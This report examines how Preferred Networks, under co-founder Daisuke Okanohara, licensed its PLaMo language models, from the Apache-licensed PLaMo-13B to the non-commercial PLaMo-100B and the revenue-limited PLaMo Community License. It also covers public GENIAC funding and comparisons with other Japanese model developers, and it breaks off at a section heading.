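# Daisuke Okanohara and the licensing of the PLaMo language models

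## Okanohara, Preferred Networks and what "open" means for a language model

Daisuke Okanohara is a Japanese computer scientist who co-founded the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks (PFN) in March 2014 and has run it since November 2025. The company's products include PLaMo, a family of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and translate. PFN released PLaMo-13B in September 2023 under a licence that let anyone use it for any purpose. Most of the PLaMo models that PFN has offered for download since then have licences that limit commercial use. Okanohara has argued publicly that Japan must keep building its own models. Whether the licences are consistent with this argument depends partly on his role in the company and partly on what a company gives away when it calls a model open.

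### Okanohara and the two companies

Okanohara started a first company, Preferred Infrastructure, with Toru Nishikawa and others in 2006 while still a graduate student, and received a doctorate in computer science from the University of Tokyo in 2010, according to the biographies printed with *Co-Founders' Message*, a joint statement by Nishikawa and Okanohara. The company made language-processing and other software. In *Transforming AI into an infrastructure that supports society*, an interview with the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun, Okanohara traced its search engine business to a project funded by Mitou Youth, a public programme for young engineers. The founders turned to AI in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet achieved dramatic results in image recognition. They separated the search business and set up PFN to apply the new methods to factories, robots and materials.

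Okanohara's titles at PFN have changed often, and have included executive vice president, chief operating officer and chief executive researcher. The changes probably matter less than they seem to. PFN explained in its *Notice Regarding Title Name Changes* that the co-founders take critical decisions together "as partners without distinction of rank". It described the arrangement in much the same way in its *Notice Regarding Title Change* (2025), when Okanohara became chief technology officer as well as chief researcher that February. On 26 November 2025, Nishikawa became chairman and Okanohara chief executive (*Notice Regarding Title Changes*, 2025), a post that Okanohara's own slides render as president (代表取締役社長). This shared decision-making suggests that Okanohara was not a head of research on whom management imposed the PLaMo licences of 2023 and 2024, although the notices do not show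 who decided any particular term.

Outside the company, Okanohara has written several Japanese books, alone and with others, on deep learning, diffusion models (the technique behind many image generators) and foundation models. Okanohara also sits on the expert committee for Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, according to the opening slides of Okanohara (2026), *生成AIの進化と未来* ("The evolution and future of generative AI"), a talk at the finance ministry's research institute in April 2026.

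The same slides show how much of the AI business PFN tries to cover. It has designed its own MN-Core processors since 2016, and it runs computing clusters and rents out capacity on them. Besides PLaMo, it trains a model that calculates the energy of materials atom by atom, which powers Matlantis, a simulator used by more than 150 organisations. It also sells a carrying robot, Kachaka. The company has about 350 employees, according to its October 2025 factsheet (Preferred Networks, 2025). Nishikawa and Okanohara justify this range of work by arguing that developing models shows what future chips will have to do, and that knowing which chips are coming guides the models. The range also helps commercially, because a company of this kind can give away a model's weights and still earn money from customisation, computing and finished products. A company with only the model to sell cannot easily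 do this.

For a time PLaMo had its own company, Preferred Elements (PFE), which PFN split off on 1 November 2023. According to Preferred Networks' *PFN Establishes New Subsidiary Preferred Elements* (2023), PFE was to develop and sell a multimodal foundation model, meaning one general model for text, images, sound and other data. PFN had named Okanohara as PFE's president when it announced the plan that September, and his slides from March and May 2024 list him as president.

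PFE no longer exists as a separate company. PFN arranged to absorb it on 1 July 2025, and PFN's October 2025 factsheet does not list it among its main subsidiaries. In *PFN to Absorb and Merge with Subsidiary PFE* (2025), Preferred Networks said the merger was meant to strengthen development, make better use of management resources and deploy PLaMo more widely, and promised no major change in development policy. PFE's intellectual property went to PFN with the rest of the business, so a firm that wants terms for a model from the PFE years now has to deal with PFN.

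### What a company can publish, and what a licence permits

Publishing a language model can mean releasing several different things. The most important are the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. PLaMo-13B has about 13 billion of them. During training, software repeatedly uses the model to predict the next piece of a text, then adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. The trained weights contain whatever the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines or train it further for their own purposes.

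Weights are of little use without code that tells a computer how to combine them, so a release normally includes code for inference (running the finished model). It does not necessarily include the training code, settings or data. For PLaMo-13B, PFN built a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Japanese and English, then trained the model for nearly a month on 480 Nvidia A100 processors belonging to a public research institute. An outsider with only the weights and inference code can adapt the model but cannot reproduce it or check what was in the training data, for instance whether it included questions later used to test the model.

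Preferred Networks released the code and parameters needed for inference, according to its announcement, *PFN Releases PLaMo-13B Open-Source Large Language Model in Japanese and English* (2023). Some releases include more. In a talk on the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, Smith (2025) reserved the phrase "fully open" for models that come with their data, weights, code and training recipes.

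A person who has a model's files can use it, but they also need permission, which the licence gives. For example, a translation agency with yearly sales of three billion yen might want to use a language model on its clients' contracts.

PFN released PLaMo-13B under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open source licence. The agency could therefore train the model further on legal texts, charge clients for the output and even sell the altered model, without paying PFN or asking its permission. It only had to meet some formalities, such as including the licence text and copyright notices with any copy it passed on.

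A non-commercial licence would stop the agency much earlier. Its staff could download the weights and study how well the model handles contracts, but the agency would need a separate agreement with the owner before its first paid job. PFN's own PLaMo Community License sets a revenue limit instead. PFN published four translation models under it in November 2026, and explained in *翻訳特化モデル「PLaMo 3 Translate」をオープンウェイトで公開しました* (2026) ("We have released the translation model PLaMo 3 Translate with open weights") that companies and individuals with revenue of up to one billion yen in their latest financial year could use them for business free of charge. The agency, with revenue of three billion yen, would have to reach an agreement with PFN first, while a rival with half a billion could start at once.

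Nothing in the model files enforces that difference. PFN demonstrated the smallest of the four models translating English into Japanese on a phone in flight mode. A model running offline sends no reports to PFN, and PFN can't turn it off remotely. The revenue limit therefore works only if companies keep to their agreements or fear the consequences of breaking them.

With a closed model, the agency never receives the weights. It sends its text to the owner's service over the internet and pays for the use, or negotiates a private contract. PFN has also sold PLaMo this way, and began offering PLaMo Prime through a programming interface in December 2024. The agency does not have to run the model itself, but its clients' contracts pass through another company's computers, and the owner can change the model or its price. "Open" and "closed" therefore describe individual releases rather than companies,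 and PFN has made releases of both kinds.

### Why a revenue limit is not open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, maintains the definition of open source that most of the software world accepts. Two of the ten conditions in its Open Source Definition bear on PLaMo. Clause 5 prohibits discrimination against persons or groups, and clause 6 prohibits restrictions on using the program in a particular field of endeavour, such as business. A ban on business use directly violates clause 6. A revenue limit is milder, since it lets many businesses use the model, but it violates clause 5 because it withholds a right from some users based on who they are.

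The meaning of "open source" was disputed in Japan only weeks before PFN released PLaMo-13B. In August 2023 the Matsuo Laboratory at the University of Tokyo announced a Japanese model, Weblab-10B, as open source, although its Creative Commons licence forbade commercial use. The press repeated the claim. Critics objected online, while supporters of the laboratory insisted that a non-commercial model could still be open source. The laboratory eventually admitted that it had misused the term and promised to respect the OSI's definition. Shuji Sado of Open Source Group Japan, a small organisation that promotes that definition, describes the dispute in a message to an OSI mailing list, Sado (2023), *Cases that forced the AI industry to recognize the misuse*.

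In the same exchange, Stefano Maffulli of the OSI, which had publicly disputed Meta's description of its Llama 2 model as open source, conceded that many people in AI still considered the model open source, or open enough. They have a point about a small firm's daily work. A shop with sales of fifty million yen can do nearly the same things with a PLaMo model under its revenue-limited licence as it could under an Apache licence. But if the shop builds a tool on the model and a large retailer wants to run it, the retailer does not inherit the free permission. The shop also loses that permission if its own sales grow far enough. An open source licence spares all later users from having to ask permission, which is a large part of its use to people who build on other people's work.

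An even stricter standard requires more than a permissive licence on the weights. The OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition in 2024, and Open Source Group Japan's *Public Proposal for Building an Open AI Society and Digital Sovereignty* urges the government to apply it to publicly funded models. The group wants developers to release source code, weights, architecture details, training data and documentation together. PLaMo-13B predates that definition and would fall short of the group's list. It is safest to say only that the model had open weights and an open source licence.

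PFN has changed how it describes the openness of its models. It called PLaMo-13B open source, which was accurate for that model's licence. In its 2025 merger announcement, it said PLaMo 2 8B had an "open license", although only individuals and small businesses may use that model commercially without further agreement. Readers could easily think the licence was more permissive than it was. In its November 2026 announcement, PFN used the accurate term, "open-weight", which it defined as describing a model whose maker has published the weights needed to run it on one's own equipment. That definition does not include permission for business use.

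### Whose statements they are

Press releases, licence texts and product pages give the position of Preferred Networks (PFN). This report treats posts on PFN's technical blog the same way, even though engineers sign them. Readers would not take Hideaki Imamura's June 2026 post announcing PLaMo 3.0 Prime, for example, as his personal view on licensing. Okanohara gives his own views in talks and interviews, on X as @hillbig, and in a PFN Blog series, 岡野原大輔のランチタイムトーク ("Daisuke Okanohara's Lunchtime Talk"). Signed comments in press releases fall between company statements and personal views. One such comment, which Okanohara gave on becoming chief executive, discusses practical results, teamwork and customers but does not mention openness.

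Okanohara's most direct personal statement on releasing PLaMo comes from a March 2024 workshop on language processing. *大規模言語モデル開発の展望と今後の課題* ("Prospects and challenges in developing large language models"; Okanohara, 2024) describes a plan by PFE, of which he was president, to build a model with 100 billion parameters and, after checking its safety, publish the pretrained model and the know-how behind it. PFE would sell API access and licences, and would use what it had learned to develop commercial models. One slide lists what PFE would make public: source code for purposes such as fine-tuning, the pretrained weights and the know-how. The list does not include training data. Okanohara took that slide from material for GENIAC, a government programme that supports Japanese developers of generative AI, so its wording may not be his own, but a later slide repeats the plan without the GENIAC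 label.

The Japanese word on the slides, 公開, means making something public and does not specify the terms. A company could keep the promise with either an Apache licence or a non-commercial one, but the plan to sell licences fits a non-commercial licence better.

Two talks from May 2024 don't settle the matter either. In Okanohara (2024), *今後の生成AIに必要な研究開発* ("Research and development needed for generative AI"), given to an education ministry panel, Okanohara repeated the plan to publish after safety checks, now with help from universities, and urged the state to give researchers access to the most advanced models. Researchers could have that access without a free licence, or even a download. Ten days later, in a trade fair talk, Okanohara (2024), *生成AIの進化と今後の展望* ("The evolution and outlook of generative AI"), he said that open models were catching up with closed ones, which describes the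 field but does not commit PFN to anything.

The April 2026 talk argues for Japanese models but does not discuss PLaMo's licences. Okanohara gives no reason for a ban on business use or for a revenue limit in any of these four sets of slides, though the posts on X or the Lunchtime Talk series may contain one. PFN, as a company, has said it chose the Apache licence because it wanted many people to do research and run tests with PLaMo-13B.

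## PLaMo-13B and PLaMo-100B, from a free licence to a non-commercial one

PFN began building language models in spring 2023 and released PLaMo-13B on 28 September of that year. In October 2024 it published the weights of PLaMo-100B, a model nearly eight times as large, but businesses needed a separate agreement to use them. PFN had planned from the start to sell a larger model, so the change in licensing was less abrupt than it appears.

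### A free model and a plan for a paid one

The supercomputers at Preferred Networks (PFN) were too small to train PLaMo-13B. According to PFN's technical blog, its engineers used the equivalent of about a month on 128 of the company's A100 processors to test training methods. They then trained the model on the public research institute's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), which PFN accessed through the first support programme for builders of large language models.

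Preferred Networks (PFN) announced a training dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, but its model card, *PLaMo-13B*, lists 1.5 trillion "trained tokens", of which 1.32 trillion were English. Both figures could be right, since training can go through part of a dataset more than once, but PFN did not explain the difference. All the text came from public collections. The English came from RedPajama, and the Japanese came from Wikipedia and mC4, a set of web pages. PFN left out Books3, a collection of books that its distributors withdrew that August. Outsiders could therefore look up the main sources, but not the exact dataset that PFN made from them.

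PFN released the weights and inference code of PLaMo-13B so that many people could do research and run tests, and had kept the model small enough for one standard GPU server. Its engineers added that people could use the model without limitations, "such as generating or filtering a dataset", a freedom PFN did not offer with PLaMo-100B.

In the same announcement, Preferred Networks said that its planned subsidiary PFE would develop a far larger multimodal model and aimed to launch it commercially in 2024. It described PLaMo-13B as experience for that project. The engineers' blog post ended with job openings. A free model could bring PFN testers and applicants with few lost sales, because the product it meant to sell was not yet ready. PFN did not give this as a reason, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it meant to give away its later models too.

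PLaMo-13B would probably have been hard to sell in any case. PFN claimed that it was among the world's best models of its size for Japanese and English combined, but the detailed results from 2023 are mixed. In English it was about as good as the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and weaker than the 13-billion-parameter version. On a Japanese common-sense test it scored 53.4, against 61.6 for Weblab-10B, the model whose licence had just caused the dispute over the term "open source". A smaller model from Stability AI scored 27.7 on the same test, then 75.9 after PFN's engineers changed the prompt. The engineers acknowledged that a model about half the size could match PLaMo-13B in either language alone.

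### Two instruction-tuned versions

PLaMo-13B was a base model, so it continued text but was not good at following requests. In October 2023 PFN added two instruction-tuned versions, one under the Apache License 2.0 and the other under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets people share and adapt a work for non-commercial purposes only. The second version had its licence file by 26 October, according to the file history of Preferred Networks' *plamo-13b-instruct-nc* (2023).

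Preferred Networks (PFN) almost certainly released two instruction-tuned versions of PLaMo-13B because of the instruction data. Their model cards are nearly identical, but the card for *PLaMo-13B-Instruct-NC* cites Stanford Alpaca and the card for *PLaMo-13B-Instruct* does not. Alpaca is a set of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model and released for non-commercial use. PFN evidently copied the Apache version's card from the non-commercial one, because its warning mistakenly refers to "PLaMo-13B-Instruct-NC", so PFN probably removed the Alpaca reference on purpose. For the non-commercial version, PFN listed a Japanese translation of Alpaca along with translations of three other instruction and conversation datasets and some news articles.

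The first non-commercial PLaMo licence is therefore weak evidence of PFN's business plans. PFN included a restriction that came with the data, and gave businesses a version without it.

### What PFE built with GENIAC's support

PFE started training PLaMo-100B in February 2024 with support from the government's GENIAC programme. Its engineers trained the model from scratch instead of adapting a foreign model such as Llama 3. The paper *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi et al., 2024) describes training on 2 trillion tokens, about 0.7 trillion of them Japanese. The engineers could not find enough good Japanese text in public datasets, so they built their own dataset from 20 snapshots of a web archive. They extracted and filtered the Japanese text and removed duplicates, which left about 460 billion tokens.

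PFE had only one chance to train the model during the project, the PFN engineer Shuji Suzuki recalled in GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025). The engineers took precautions against instability, which can ruin a long training run. They rescaled some of the numbers the model uses to relate words, a method called QK normalisation, and added a penalty, the z-loss, to keep the model's raw scores for possible next words from drifting too far. Training went smoothly, but Abe and colleagues could not tell whether the precautions had helped, because a comparison run would have cost too much.

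PFE reported rapid progress on Jaster, a collection of Japanese language tests. In May 2024 a provisional version scored 0.71, against 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-4. That September, *Post-training completed for PLaMo-100B, a proprietary LLM with 100 billion parameters* (Nakago, 2024) announced that the instruction-tuned version had overtaken GPT-4. These claims covered only one set of tests, but they show that PFE thought it had something it could sell.

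### The non-commercial licence

Downloading PLaMo-100B requires accepting Preferred Networks' *PLaMo Non-Commercial License Agreement*, which permits only personal and academic use. It prohibits use in any business, and research or development for models and services "intended for commercial applications". The translation agency from the earlier example could not use these weights even to test whether a paid service was worth building.

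The licence is also much stricter than CC BY-NC 4.0. Users may adapt PLaMo-100B, but they may not give the original or the adapted version to anyone else, even free of charge. A university group that trained the model further on medical texts could publish its findings but not its weights. To check the work, another group would have to download the original and repeat the training. PFN also requires users to put "PLaMo" at the start of an adapted model's name, but this matters little because they cannot share the model.

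Users own the text they generate and may publish it if they say where it came from. They may not use it to train other language models, although PFN had recommended PLaMo-13B for making datasets a year earlier. The licence also prohibits using the model in areas such as finance, education and medicine, where it could seriously affect people. Another clause prohibits damaging the reputation of PFN or anyone else, which might worry researchers who want to publish unflattering results.

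PFN can end the agreement whenever it likes, and users must then stop using the model and delete it, along with any adapted versions they have made. PFN cannot withdraw permission in this way under the Apache licence. The difference may not matter for a student's experiment, but a laboratory would take a risk by basing several years of work on PLaMo-100B.

PFN offered companies a separate commercial licence for the same model through a contact form on the download page, which listed no price or terms. This offer shows that the training data did not require a ban on business use, as the data for PLaMo-13B-Instruct-NC probably had. In the later instruction training, PFE's engineers avoided the outputs of closed models such as GPT-4 and any data that restricted commercial use.

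### The business plan behind it

Preferred Elements (PFE) had planned this arrangement months before the release. Its May 2024 progress report to GENIAC listed three sources of income: API access to the model, licences for the model, and engineering and consulting work to adapt it. PFE promised to publish the weights, fine-tuning code and know-how listed in Okanohara's March slides. It was also working on image and speech versions and testing a trillion-parameter language model, but for these it promised to share only what it had learned.

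Under the licence intended in the report, research and academic use would be free and commercial use would be paid, although PFE would settle the final scope after checking safety and economic viability. In his slides from the same spring, Okanohara promised to make the model public without giving the terms, but the report shows that by May at the latest the company he led intended to charge businesses.

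The economic check explains the licence better than the safety one. If PFE had chosen the Apache licence, any cloud company could have run PLaMo-100B on its own machines and sold access without paying PFE. That would have threatened PFE's income from API access and removed most of the reason to buy a licence, leaving mainly the consulting. Safety concerns could justify withholding the weights or checking who receives them, but they are a weaker reason to charge businesses while letting individuals download the same model.

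PFN also launched a paid service, PLaMo Prime, in December 2024. It had improved the service's model with feedback from a trial of an earlier version, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN Launches Flagship Japan-Made Large Language Model PLaMo Prime* (2024). Business customers paid to use this more finished model, hosted by PFN, while researchers could study the PLaMo-100B base model on their own machines.

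### Whether public money required publication

The state helped pay for PLaMo-100B, even though the model has a non-commercial licence. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) opened the first GENIAC call in November 2023. The programme would pay half of large companies' computing costs and a fixed amount for smaller ones, and Google Cloud would supply the machines, according to METI's *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting the Development of Generative AI Foundation Models* (2023). PFE very probably entered through this call, since it began training in February 2024.

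In a notice of 22 September 2023, before the call opened, the ministry (METI) said that assessors would give particular weight to performance and openness, but that publication would not be required. It described these criteria as provisional, but NEDO, the public agency that ran the grants, repeated the condition in its rules for a follow-up call in February 2024. The rules for the call in between were therefore probably the same.

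Both documents listed openness under practical use and commercialisation, next to expected market size. NEDO's February rules also required applicants to submit a business plan and to report on commercialisation every year for five years. If a project made money, NEDO could ask the company to repay some or all of the grant. GENIAC expected the companies it supported to earn money from their models, and a licence that charged businesses fitted that aim.

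PFE's promise to publish the weights may well have helped its application, but releasing them under a non-commercial licence was enough to keep that promise. NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築* ("Building a large multimodal foundation model with 100B/1T parameters"), a summary of the finished project, lists the published items alongside the same three sources of income and presents the two as compatible. In its plans for later GENIAC calls, which it revised in January 2026, METI went further and asked companies developing specialised models to publish their results.

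The difference in purpose explains better than public support why PFN gave away PLaMo-13B and restricted PLaMo-100B. PLaMo-13B was PFN's first large attempt at a language model, while PFE developed PLaMo-100B as the basis of a business. Public support cannot explain the different licences, because PFN trained PLaMo-13B on a public computer too.

### Okanohara's part in the decision

Okanohara is not known to have explained either licence publicly. PFN's announcement of PLaMo-13B does not quote him. The technical report on PLaMo-100B lists him among 19 authors in alphabetical order, so his listing is not evidence of what part he had in choosing the licence. As president of PFE, he shares responsibility for its plan to charge businesses, but the published reasons are the company's.

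PFN soon dropped the complete ban on business use. In February 2025 it released PLaMo 2 8B under the new PLaMo Community License, which it said allowed commercial use under certain conditions.

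## The PLaMo Community License and the models released under it

In February 2025, PFN released two models from its second PLaMo generation under different licences. PLaMo 2 1B, with about one billion parameters, came out under the Apache License 2.0. The licence file in *plamo-2-1b* dates from 6 February. PLaMo 2 8B, with about eight billion parameters, followed under the new PLaMo Community License. Kentaro Imajo introduced this licence on PFN's technical blog on 25 February, in a post whose title describes the licence as open.

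PFN probably licensed the two models differently because the larger one was worth more. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (Chubachi et al., 2025) reported that the 8B model performed about as well as PLaMo-100B, for which PFN had been offering businesses a paid licence. The 8B model is also much cheaper to run. Under an Apache licence, it would have been a free substitute for PLaMo-100B, while the 1B model posed little risk of that kind.

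### What the licence permits

There are two slightly different copies of the licence. PFN published one in 2026 on the download page for its *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base*. The other, PFN's *PLaMo Community License Agreement*, is in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences. This copy has the same 13 articles, plus a few lines that mainly require users to respect any other licences on parts of a model. The commercial terms are identical, and PFN restated the main ones in November 2026. The catalogue's editors class the licence as "source-available", not as open source.

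Article 1 defines commercial use as anything beyond personal or academic use. This includes use "within the USER's organizational frameworks", and Preferred Networks confirmed in its November 2026 notice that in-house work counts. A company whose staff translate their own emails with a PLaMo model is therefore a commercial user, even if it sells nothing made with the model.

Article 3 applies the one-billion-yen limit to affiliated companies too, and requires commercial users to register with PFN beforehand. Anyone who fails either condition needs a separate commercial licence, even for a trial. In its notice, PFN invites readers to test the translation models on documents they handle before adopting them, but a large company that did so at work would, strictly, need an agreement first.

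Users may also redistribute the models, which PFN's 2024 non-commercial licence prohibited. Article 4 requires them to include a copy of the licence, make sure recipients comply with it, display the words "Built with PLaMo" and put "PLaMo" in the name of any AI model they create. These duties are light for a research group but matter more to a company that wants to sell a model under its own brand.

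PFN also dropped its ban on training other language models on PLaMo's outputs. Article 5 allows this, but the new model counts as a derived model and has to stay under the same licence. If a developer uses PLaMo 2 8B to write Japanese questions and answers, then trains another company's small model on them, the developer cannot release the trained model under the Apache licence, even though it may contain none of PLaMo's weights. The revenue limit also applies to everyone who uses that model.

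The prohibited uses in Article 6 include crime, false information and damage to the reputation of PFN or others, and PFN can add anything it "reasonably determines to be inappropriate". Unlike the 2024 licence, this one does not ban use in whole fields such as finance and medicine, but users must not treat the output as the sole basis for legal, medical or financial decisions. In November 2026, PFN published a model for banks under this licence, which it could hardly have done if the ban on finance had remained.

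PFN gave up its right to end the agreement at will and can now do so only after a violation. But Article 12 lets it change the terms by notifying users of the change and its starting date. The article doesn't exempt copies already downloaded, so PFN could apparently lower the revenue limit for existing users. A business that relies on the free permission bears that risk, and PFN accepts no liability to business users.

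### Four users

University laboratories have the easiest position because academic use has no revenue limit and needs no registration, as Preferred Networks (PFN) explained on its blog. This includes laboratories at large universities, whose income is far above one billion yen. A laboratory can train a PLaMo model on medical texts and publish the new weights so that other groups can check its results. A drug company that wants to use the laboratory's model in its own work needs its own permission from PFN. So does a start-up founded by the researchers, unless it is small enough to register.

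A translation firm with 900 million yen in sales and no large affiliates can register and then use the model to translate for paying clients or build a product. But the licence groups the model, derived models and outputs together as "model materials", and applies both the revenue limit and the redistribution duties to all three. Under a literal reading, the firm would have to send each client the licence along with the translation, and a client with five billion yen in revenue could not use the translation for business. Article 10 gives users all rights to their outputs, which supports the opposite reading. PFN is unlikely to want the literal reading, since it would make the free permission nearly useless to a translator, but a careful firm would ask PFN before relying on that permission.

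A subsidiary with sales of 200 million yen does not qualify for free use if its parent company has sales of 50 billion. PFN's May 2025 announcement of its first translation model mentioned only companies with revenue under one billion yen, not their affiliates, so readers could easily miss this. The rule stops a large group from getting free use through a small subsidiary, but it may also exclude companies that are independent in practice. The licence does not define "affiliated company", so a start-up in which a car maker holds a large minority stake can't tell from the text whether the car maker's sales count. The licence also does not specify whether several small affiliates should add their revenues together.

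The hardest case is a company that outgrows the revenue limit, such as a start-up that builds a customer-service product on PLaMo 2 8B when its sales are 600 million yen and later reaches 1.1 billion. PFN's explanation refers to revenue in the latest financial year, so the start-up would exceed the limit once the 1.1 billion yen year became its latest. It would then have to stop using the model commercially or obtain a new licence, with no grace period and no published price. It would own its changes to the model but not the rest of it. It could switch to a model under an Apache licence and train that on its own customer records, but if it also trained on PLaMo's old answers, the replacement would be a derived model with the same revenue limit. The start-up would therefore have few cheap alternatives when negotiating with PFN, and one that expects to grow would do well to ask about the price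 before it builds anything.

### What PFN publishes and what it sells

PFN has used the Community License for general base models and finished special-purpose models. The main exceptions since 2025 are PLaMo 2 1B, which has a less restrictive license, and PLaMo Prime, the general-purpose flagship, which PFN sells.

| Model | Release | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| PLaMo 2 1B | February 2025 | Apache License 2.0 |
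| PLaMo 2 8B | February 2025 | PLaMo Community License |
| PLaMo Translate | May 2025 | PLaMo Community License |
| PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base | 2026 | PLaMo Community License |
| PLaMo 3 Translate (0.8B, 2B, 8B and 31B) | 5 November 2026 | PLaMo Community License |
| PLaMo 3.0 Fin (8B) | 9 November 2026 | PLaMo Community License |
| PLaMo Prime | Several versions since December 2024 | Paid service or contract |

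Preferred Networks' *PFN Launches PLaMo Translate Large Language Model Specialized for Japanese Text Translation* (2025) describes three ways PFN offered the model. Anyone could try it on a website, translating up to 5,000 characters at a time between Japanese and English. Small companies could download it and run it for free. Larger companies could buy it, with customised models and help fitting it to their business. GENIAC also supported this model's development.

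PFN developed the PLaMo 3 NICT models jointly with the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public institute. It made the 31B version listed above by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model with 120 billion parameters. The download page gives the proportions of English, Japanese and code in the larger model's three trillion training tokens, and names some of the public datasets. It also directs anyone who wants an instruction-tuned model to PLaMo 3.0 Prime. According to NICT, PFN independently developed the beta version of that model from the joint models and released it in March 2026. A small company could instruction-tune the free base model itself, but many lack the necessary skills and data.

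PFN does publish some instruction-tuned models, such as PLaMo 3.0 Fin, an 8B model for financial firms. It is built on the PLaMo 3 NICT 8B base model and can search the web or query a company's database. FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026) confirms that it is under the Community License. Most banks have revenue far above one billion yen, so they need a contract. Since June 2025, PFN has offered to train models on a financial firm's own data, and it presents PLaMo 3.0 Fin as a starting point for that paid work.

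PFN offers PLaMo Prime through its own API, through Amazon's Bedrock marketplace, and for installation on customers' own machines. In May 2025, PFN improved the model and cut its price to a quarter or less of the previous level. In October 2025, it launched PLaMo 2.1 Prime, which was better at carrying out tasks as an agent. The price cut suggests that even PFN's flagship model faces strong competition.

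The Japanese cloud company Sakura Internet also rents out the instruction-tuned models PLaMo 2.0 31B and 2.1 31B under its *PLaMo ライセンス契約* ("PLaMo licence agreement"). Customers may use the models only inside Sakura's AI service. They may not train the models further, compress them, obtain them any other way or let anyone else use them. They may publish the outputs if they label them, but may not use them to train other language models. They also may not enter personal information, which rules out many ordinary tasks, such as answering a named customer's complaint.

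A firm with 900 million yen in revenue can therefore download PLaMo 3 Translate 31B, compress it to run on the firm's own computer, train it on its past work and sell the result. The firm can only send text and use the output when it works with a general PLaMo 2 model of the same size on Sakura's service, so size alone does not decide which models PFN publishes.

### Does PFN keep back its most valuable model?

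On 7 October 2026, Preferred Networks put PLaMo 3 Translate into its own translation service and promised to publish the weights after further development. Within a month, it published every size up to 31B. The first announcement seemed to fit the simple explanation that the company publishes weaker models and keeps its best work for paying customers, but the later release counts against it.

PFN had used hundreds of times as much training data and data-generation computing for the new model as for its predecessor. It reported, partly from its own tests, that even the 0.8B version beat existing translation models more than 30 times its size. *完全オフライン、無制限、53言語対応。「日本発の翻訳AI」無償公開から数日、ゲーマー向けツールも続々登場* (2026), an article in the Japanese games magazine Game*Spark, reported from PFN's announcements that the published model was identical to the one running in PFN's service. PFN thus gave small companies,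 including possible competitors, the central part of a product it was selling.

PFN could publish the model and still sell its translation service because customers of the service pay for more than the weights. The service translates files with their formatting intact, works inside a web browser and interprets meetings. PFN left its prices unchanged when it published the model. The licence also limits competition. A small company may host PLaMo 3 Translate and charge for access only while its revenue stays under the licence's limit, and a large cloud company cannot do so without paying PFN.

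Public weights have not kept large customers away either. Japan's Digital Agency announced in *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"* that it would give its staff access to PLaMo Translate from December 2025 and extend access to other ministries from 2026. By then the model's weights had been available for months. The agency did not state a price, so the example shows demand from a large organisation but not how much PFN earned from it.

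In all these releases, PFN keeps control of its general-purpose flagship, Prime, and publishes base and specialised models with a limit that preserves sales to large users. It is unclear whether Prime is the most valuable model, because PFN has not published revenue for each product.

### Why PFN might want a limit

In its November 2026 notice, PFN said people might want the weights to work with contracts and research papers that companies cannot send to an outside server, or to run the model on phones and laptops without a connection. These are reasons to publish a model, but they do not explain the revenue limit, because a large manufacturer has more confidential documents than a small shop. PFN gave no reason for the limit in that notice or in its May 2025 press release, and Okanohara is not known to have given one either.

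The commercial explanation is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one. PFN trains its models from scratch and needs income to fund the work. In NEDO's summary of a project from the 2025 financial year, PFN and PFE named much the same sources of income as for PLaMo-100B, and reported many trials with companies that wanted a model on their own machines. Those companies would be the most likely to stop paying if they could download the same weights under an Apache licence. Small firms would bring in little money, and negotiating a contract with each could cost more than it earned. A revenue limit lets PFN give up that small income to gain more users, while still charging the companies that can fund the next model.

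Other Japanese developers have chosen less restrictive licences. In March 2025, LLM-jp, a research collaboration based at the National Institute of Informatics, decided to stop using restrictive licences, in principle, for future releases. Its 172-billion-parameter model had its own licence, which LLM-jp kept for an improved version while releasing models of up to 13 billion parameters under the Apache licence. A newer model with 73 billion parameters, which uses 22 billion of them at a time, outperformed the 172-billion-parameter model. LLM-jp released the newer model under Apache, along with the training data and details of the training, so a company of any size can build on it without asking permission.

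LLM-jp is a weak comparison for PFN because it is a public research project that doesn't depend on model sales. Stockmark, a Tokyo company that also received public support in GENIAC's first round, is a closer one. It released a 100-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, an open source licence that permits commercial use. That doesn't prove that PFN could have done the same with every later model and still paid for its research, but it does make the revenue limit look more like a business choice and less like a necessity.

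Economic research gives some support to the commercial explanation. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examines major model releases and their results on a common test, scored out of 100. For every ten points by which a model beat the best existing open model, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Large technology companies were more likely than other businesses to open their models. Habibi explains these findings as a choice between immediate income from selling access and faster progress through other people's improvements. A small company with few products has little use for those improvements, so it prefers the income. A company with many products can use them across those products, but if it dominates the market, it gains little from outsiders because it can do most of the work itself.

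PFN fits this account only in part. Its small size compared with Google or Meta would favour selling, but it has an unusually wide range of products that could benefit from better models. Keeping Prime closed and giving PLaMo 2 1B away both match Habibi's finding. Releasing PLaMo 3 Translate does not match it if PFN's own test results are right, because the model was well ahead of its open rivals. Habibi counts Meta's LLaMA as open source, so the study's category can include a model with a restrictive licence.

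The mismatch probably arises because the firm in Habibi's theory must either open a model to everyone or sell it for a further period, while the Community License lets PFN do some of both. Within days of the November release, according to Game*Spark, outside developers had built a browser extension, a desktop translator, a program that replaces English text on the screen with Japanese, and a tool that translates only the lines a game's update has changed. PFN gained these tools without paying for them, and hobbyists can use them without registering. A small game studio must register before using them on a game it sells, and a large one must negotiate with PFN.

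## Okanohara's case for Japanese models, and what open weights add to it

Okanohara made his fullest known case for Japanese language models on 24 April 2026, in his talk at the finance ministry's research institute. Some of his reasons also support publishing the weights, but others apply equally to a model that nobody outside PFN can download.

### Four objections and six answers

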